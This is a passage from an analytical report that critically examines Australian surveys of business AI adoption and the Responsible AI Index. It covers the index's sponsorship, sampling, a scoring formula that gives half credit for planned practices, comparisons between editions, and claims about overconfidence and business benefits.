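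Question wording could matter just as much. The Bureau asked businesses which information and communication technologies they used, from a list that included AI. It warns that the question is not designed to measure the extent of use. An owner who sometimes asks a chatbot to draft an advertisement might not think to tick the AI option. The tracker has a separate question on AI, a broad definition and an answer for limited use, all of which make it easier to say yes.

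It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the panel and how much from the wording. Separating the two would require putting the same question to both kinds of sample. The Bureau plans more questions on AI in its 2026–27 survey, which should at least show whether its single tick-box missed occasional users. Until then, 12% is the better-founded figure for businesses that regard AI as one of their technologies. The share that uses AI at all is probably higher, but the tracker can't show how much higher.

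Estimates of serious use are much closer together. Treasury told the treasurer that about two in three businesses say they use AI in some way but fewer than one in ten say they have adopted it significantly, according to Dynamic Business' *Why most small businesses using AI still aren’t seeing productivity gains*. The Council of Small Business Organisations Australia found that 14% of small businesses had integrated AI meaningfully. Both estimates of serious use are near the tracker's 7% for broad use and the Bureau's 12%. The estimates seem to differ mostly over businesses that use AI lightly.

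### Whether National Australia Bank's survey is independent support

Survey results from National Australia Bank (NAB) appear to confirm the tracker's. NAB's *Embracing AI* (2026) found that 42% of about 670 SMEs were using AI in November and December 2025. Its *Unlocking AI Potential* (2026) put the figure at 40% for the first quarter of 2026. Hickin (2026) wrote in *Building AI capability through collaboration* that the bank's findings "mirror" the tracker's.

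NAB counted the 14% of firms that planned to introduce AI separately from those already using it. If the tracker's rate includes planned use, the comparable NAB figure is 56%, well above the tracker's 43% to 45%. Part of the difference may be because NAB left out farms, which rarely use AI.

The industry results don't match well either. Only 22% of retailers in the bank's survey used AI, although retail was among the tracker's leading sectors in early 2025. Some of the bank's industry groups are probably very small. Its results for accommodation, cafes and restaurants (50% using AI, 39% planning to and 11% neither) match a sample of 18 firms split 9, 7 and 2.

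NAB's survey is separate from the tracker and asks its own questions, so it is some evidence that AI use among SMEs is well above 12%. But NAB doesn't explain how it chose the firms or whether it weighted the answers. Hickin links the research to the bank's own business customers, who may not be typical of SMEs. If the firms that answer the bank's surveys are also more digital than average, the two surveys could share the same bias. The centre and the bank now run AI education for small businesses together. They announced this after the bank had collected its data, so it isn't a reason to doubt the numbers, but it gives the centre a reason to stress that the two surveys agree.

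## The Responsible AI Index and how its score is built

In 2025 the organisations in the Responsible AI Index, all of which used AI or were introducing it, scored an average of 43 out of 100 for their responsible AI practices. The index gives half credit for planned practices, so the score is higher than the share of listed practices actually in place, which was about 32% by the organisations' own account.

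### Who owns it and who pays for it

Catriona Wallace, who ran the consultancy Ethical AI Advisory, came up with the index and developed it with Fifth Quadrant. She and Fifth Quadrant own it jointly, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025). The insurer IAG and the telecommunications company Telstra sponsored the first edition in 2021. IAG and the toll-road operator Transurban sponsored the 2022 edition, which came out in 2023. The National AI Centre has sponsored the index since 2024.

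The government planned to use the index before it began paying for it. In March 2023, *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023), a ministerial brief from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, described the index as a chance to benchmark the success of the department's policies, including the Responsible AI Network. The department also intended to use it as "a measure of success" for new initiatives.

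The centre therefore pays for a survey that its department meant to use to judge their work. In 2025 Fifth Quadrant also revised the list of practices to match the centre's Voluntary AI Safety Standard. There is no sign that any of this has inflated the results. The average score fell by a point that year, and Fifth Quadrant reported it.

### Who answers the survey

For the 2025 edition, 418 people who help decide their organisation's AI strategy filled in a 15-minute questionnaire between 2 April and 5 May. Fifth Quadrant found them through an online panel for business surveys. All worked in organisations with at least 20 employees, and the most common job titles were chief information or technology officer and general manager.

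These organisations are larger and use AI more than the typical Australian business. About a quarter have 1,000 or more employees, and 42% use AI broadly, compared with 7% in the tracker. Another 42% use it in a limited part of the organisation, and the remaining 16% are still implementing it. Fifth Quadrant doesn't report any weighting for 2025, so the average score applies only to the organisations in the sample, not to Australian business as a whole.

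The respondents also assess their own companies. Someone who runs a company's AI strategy has some reason to rate its responsibility generously, and nobody asks for documents to support the answers.

### How the score works

The questionnaire lists 45 practices in five groups, which Fifth Quadrant calls dimensions. An organisation gets 2 points for each practice it has implemented, 1 point for each it plans to implement and nothing for the rest. Fifth Quadrant then rescales each dimension to a maximum of 20:

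dimension score = 20 × (2 × practices in place + practices planned) / (2 × practices in the dimension)

Suppose a freight company with 150 staff uses AI to plan routes and screen job applicants. It has 14 of the practices in place and plans another 10.

| Dimension | Practices | In place | Planned | Points | Score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and oversight | 13 | 4 | 3 | 11 of 26 | 8.5 |
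| Safety and resilience | 11 | 3 | 2 | 8 of 22 | 7.3 |
| Fairness | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 of 14 | 5.7 |
| Transparency | 8 | 4 | 1 | 9 of 16 | 11.3 |
| Explainability and contestability | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 of 12 | 10.0 |

The company scores 43, the same as the 2025 average. Without its ten plans, it would score 31. If it announced plans for every practice it lacks, it would score 66, even if nothing else in the company changed.

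A company that plans to adopt every practice but has implemented none scores 50, the same as a company that has implemented half of the practices in each dimension and plans no more. That score puts both in the "Implementing" segment, which Fifth Quadrant describes as "actively implementing responsible AI with solid frameworks".

Few organisations are likely to be that lopsided, but about a quarter of the average score in 2024 came from practices that organisations had planned and not yet implemented. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) gives the share of organisations that had implemented or planned each practice. Putting those shares through the formula gives about 33 points for practices in place and 11 for plans, which together match the reported average of 44. In that edition a plan had to be for the next 12 months, but nobody checks later whether the organisation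 carried it out.

The rescaling makes each dimension count equally however many practices it contains, so a practice in a shorter list adds more to the score. Implementing one of the 6 explainability and contestability practices adds 3.3 points, while implementing one of the 13 accountability practices adds 1.5. The freight company would gain about twice as many points from setting up a way for rejected applicants to seek redress as from naming who is responsible for the screening tool. Fifth Quadrant gives no reason for weighting these practices differently, and the difference is probably just a result of the lengths of the lists.

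The formula also treats every practice as applicable to every organisation. For example, one practice requires documentation of the model's architecture and training, which a company that only buys AI products may be unable to get.

### Four editions and two methods

| Edition | Organisations | Average score | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 416 | 62 | Mostly self-ratings |
| 2022 | 439 | 62 | Mostly self-ratings |
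| 2024 | 413 | 44 | 38 practices |
| 2025 | 418 | 43 | 45 practices |

The fall from 62 to 44 reflects a new method. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2022*, three-quarters of the old score came from respondents rating their organisation from 0 to 10 on 16 statements, such as having leaders who are clearly accountable for AI. The other quarter came from how many of 13 actions the organisation had taken. Organisations had taken about 23% of those actions on average in 2022, which would contribute about 6 points to the average score of 62. The other 56 or so points would have come from the ratings, which implies an average rating of about 7.5 out of 10.

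In 2024 Fifth Quadrant dropped the self-ratings from the score and warned that most of that year's data could not be compared with earlier years. It also stopped surveying organisations that only intended to use AI, which had made up 11% of the 2022 sample. Excluding them should have raised the average score, if it had any effect.

The old and new methods also produce different rankings by size. In 2022 the smallest organisations, with 20 to 99 employees, had the highest average, at 64 against 62 for the largest, but in 2025 they had the lowest. Small organisations may have rated themselves more generously, though their average had risen by 6 points in a single year, so the 2022 ranking may not have been reliable.

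The fall from 44 to 43 means very little. Judging from the averages of the four segments, scores have a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, so with samples of this size a change of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. Fifth Quadrant had also added practices to the list.

### What the 2025 survey found

| Segment | Score | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 | Average practices in place, 2025 |
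|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 0–24 | 16% | 17% | 4–5 |
| Developing | 25–49 | 48% | 48% | 11–12 |
| Implementing | 50–69 | 28% | 23% | 18–19 |
| Leading | 70–100 | 8% | 12% | 32–33 |

The most common practice, at 49%, was keeping comprehensive documentation of how the organisation developed its AI, including data sources, model architecture and training. This figure is hard to take literally because only 34% of organisations develop AI systems themselves and 18% pay a software company to build them, so at most 52% would have a development process of their own to document. Some respondents probably counted records of how they set up a product they had bought.

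Next came materials explaining how the AI reaches decisions (42%), reviewing data and algorithms for bias (41%), telling staff and customers about the use of AI (41%) and telling users what happens to their personal data (40%).

Only 21% of organisations checked a supplier's claims about performance, the least common practice, even though 67% use AI from outside suppliers. The homewares retailer in the earlier example, which asked its supplier for proof of testing, would be unusual even among these larger organisations. Only 23% had oversight measures designed for systems that learn or act autonomously, and 24% required training for the people who develop and deploy AI. A quarter had assigned clear responsibility for using AI responsibly, and a quarter had assessed risks to human rights.

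Scores rose with organisation size, from 40 for those with 20 to 99 employees to 47 for those with 1,000 or more, with 41 and 45 for the two size bands in between. This 7-point gap is probably not due to chance. Differences between industries are much less reliable. Retail and hospitality ranked last in 2024 and among the leaders in 2025, but the sector had only about 50 respondents each year, so the change is more likely to be due to chance than to real improvement.

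Fifth Quadrant also counted how many of ten high-risk uses of AI each organisation had, including AI agents, recruitment and prices that change with a customer's past behaviour. Organisations with six or more scored 58 on the index, against 34 for those with none or one. Fifth Quadrant takes this as a sign that organisations match their safeguards to their risks, but they do so only in part. About half of the high-risk group had not carried out regular, rigorous testing, and about half had not assessed the effects of their systems on people.

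A third of respondents (33%) said they had the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in place, about seven months after the government published it. The share actually following it was probably lower. Assigning responsibility for AI is part of the standard's first guardrail, but only 25% of all organisations had done this, so at least about a quarter of those claiming to have the standard in place had not. Respondents seem to have said yes too readily in general. In the Emerging segment, 81% said they had AI standards or guidelines of some kind, although the average organisation there had 4 or 5 practices in place.

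### Did more organisations become leaders?

The rise in the Leading segment got most of the attention. Fifth Quadrant put it in a press release, and HCAMag ran the headline *Rise in firms 'leading' in AI adoption, says new report*, though the index measures responsible practices rather than adoption.

In 2024, 33 of 413 organisations were Leading, and in 2025, 50 of 418. With the method used above for the tracker, the margin of error for the difference is

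1.96 × √(0.080 × 0.920/413 + 0.120 × 0.880/418) ≈ 4.1 points.

The rise was 4.0 points, just short of the usual threshold. It could be real, but the evidence is weak, particularly since the list of practices changed and neither sample was random.

The share of organisations scoring 50 or more barely changed, from 36% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Any progress was among organisations that were already doing fairly well.

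### The gap between confidence and practice

In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), the "most significant discovery" is that organisations are more confident about their safeguards than their practices justify. The widest gap, 35 percentage points, is in human oversight. While 58% gave themselves at least 8 out of 10 for having effective ways for people to control AI or step in, only 23% had implemented "specific oversight and control measures".

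The 23% refers to measures that reflect the self-learning or autonomous nature of a system. Many organisations use AI that does little on its own, and they could reasonably be confident without such measures. The survey also covers mechanisms that let people intervene in critical AI decisions, a practice that fits the confidence question much better. There, 37% had acted, which reduces the gap to 21 points.

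Other gaps also depend on which practice is compared with respondents' confidence. On contestability, 57% were confident that they explain AI decisions clearly and let people challenge them. Fifth Quadrant compares this with the 30% that had set up recourse for people harmed by AI, but the gap is smaller against the 36% that had a formal process for challenging decisions or the 42% that had explanatory materials. For testing and monitoring, Fifth Quadrant reports a gap of 33 points, although the figures beside it give gaps of 20 and 25. The 33 may be a typo for 23, in which case testing does not have one of the widest gaps, although Fifth Quadrant says it does.

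The centre's guidance quotes a gap between 78% agreement with ethical statements and 29% implementation. That gap comes from the 2024 edition and has the same problem. For privacy and security, Fifth Quadrant compared the 84% who agreed that their systems comply with the relevant regulations with the 31% who had reported security vulnerabilities in AI systems. A company can comply with privacy law without finding a vulnerability to report. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Maturity Index 2022 Executive Summary* gave a gap of 58 points, again from different pairs, so readers can't use these figures to tell whether overconfidence is growing or shrinking.

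Still, some organisations were overconfident. Even with the better match on human oversight, at least 21% were highly confident without having a mechanism for people to intervene. Organisations' self-ratings also varied much less than their index scores. Emerging organisations rated their ability to build a responsible AI system at 6.5 out of 10 and Leading ones at 8.0, although the Leading group's average index score was five times as high (81 against 16).

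### Whether responsible AI pays

*Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool to drive productivity and trust* (2025), Fifth Quadrant's press release for the index, says that 30% of organisations report better efficiency "through responsible AI". However, respondents were rating how far AI in general had achieved various outcomes, and 30% gave 9 or 10 out of 10 for productivity and the use of resources. They may have been describing the benefits of any AI tool, such as a chatbot, whether or not they had safeguards in place.

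Fifth Quadrant separately asked organisations with AI standards or guidelines what they had gained from them. Of these, 52% chose greater efficiency and reduced risk, as did 84% of Leading organisations. Fifth Quadrant concludes that standards are effective in driving "superior business results".

The survey can't establish that responsible AI practices produce the benefits organisations report. Leading organisations differ from Emerging ones in more than their practices. 46% have at least 1,000 employees, compared with 24% of the Emerging group, and they use about six kinds of AI technology instead of two. They also have more experience. Organisations that had used AI for four years or more scored 54 on the index, against 42 for newer users. A large company with years of experience is likely to have both more safeguards and more benefits from AI, whether or not the safeguards helped. And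 because the same person reports the practices and the benefits, anyone inclined to answer positively will rate both higher.

The benefits also don't rise with the score fairly steadily, as they should if safeguards were the main cause. The share of organisations saying AI had fully achieved the outcome for revenue, profit or cash flow was 25% among Emerging organisations, 16% among Developing, 27% among Implementing and 33% among Leading. The dip may be chance, since there were only 70 Emerging organisations, but the pattern gives little support to the idea that each extra practice brings more benefit.

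Responsible practices could well be good for business, for example by catching an expensive mistake early. To show this, Fifth Quadrant would have to compare organisations of similar size and experience, or follow the same ones over several years. The government nonetheless repeats the claim in *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, a web page for businesses, which says the index shows that "even small steps" can lead to greater productivity and stronger customer trust.

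### The self-assessment tool

With the 2025 index, Fifth Quadrant released an online questionnaire, also sponsored by the centre, that lets any organisation calculate its own score and compare it with others of its size and industry. The 2021 edition also came with a self-assessment tool, although the 2025 press release described the new one as the first national tool of its kind.

By late July 2026 nearly 250 organisations had completed the new one. Fifth Quadrant reported in *Most Australian AI has no safety net* that their average score was 44. Since the survey's average was 43, the company concluded that 44 is "a fair reading of the national picture".

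The averages match, but little else does:

| Result | Survey, 2025 | Self-assessment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 43 | 44 |
| Emerging | 17% | 31% |
| Leading | 12% | 21% |
| Weakest dimension | Accountability (7 out of 20) | Fairness (7 out of 20) |
| Had engaged leaders on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Had reviewed data and algorithms for bias | 41% | 32% |
| Average rating of own ability | 7.4 out of 10 | 5.9 out of 10 |

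The tool's users were much more likely to be in the lowest level, Emerging, or the highest, Leading. The differences in those shares, 14 and 9 percentage points, are too large to be due to chance. The averages agree because the extra organisations at the bottom roughly cancel out those at the top.

One might expect this from volunteers. Some organisations probably tried the tool because they had just started and wanted help, and others because they had done a lot and wanted to see how they compared. Neither the tool's users nor the survey's panel was a random sample of Australian organisations, so their averages could match without either being close to the national average.

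Organisations using the tool may answer more candidly, since people who want advice have less reason to exaggerate. Their lower self-ratings fit that explanation, but could equally come from a different mix of organisations. A sample of fewer than 250 volunteers doesn't justify a headline about "most Australian AI". Fifth Quadrant also sells help with responsible AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding that organisations need it.

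Only 20% of the tool's users had robust processes for spotting unintended consequences or a decline in a system's performance after launch, and only 17% had oversight measures suited to autonomous systems. The survey's figure for such oversight measures was also low, at 23%. Both groups seem to find it easier to write things down or form committees than to monitor a system in use.

In June 2026, the index's home page, Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, and the company had not released a 2026 edition by early December. Fifth Quadrant now describes the index as aligned with the Guidance for AI Adoption, but it built the 2025 list around the ten guardrails, which the centre has since replaced. If it rewrites the list to fit the guidance's six practices, the next score may not be comparable with the 2025 score of 43.
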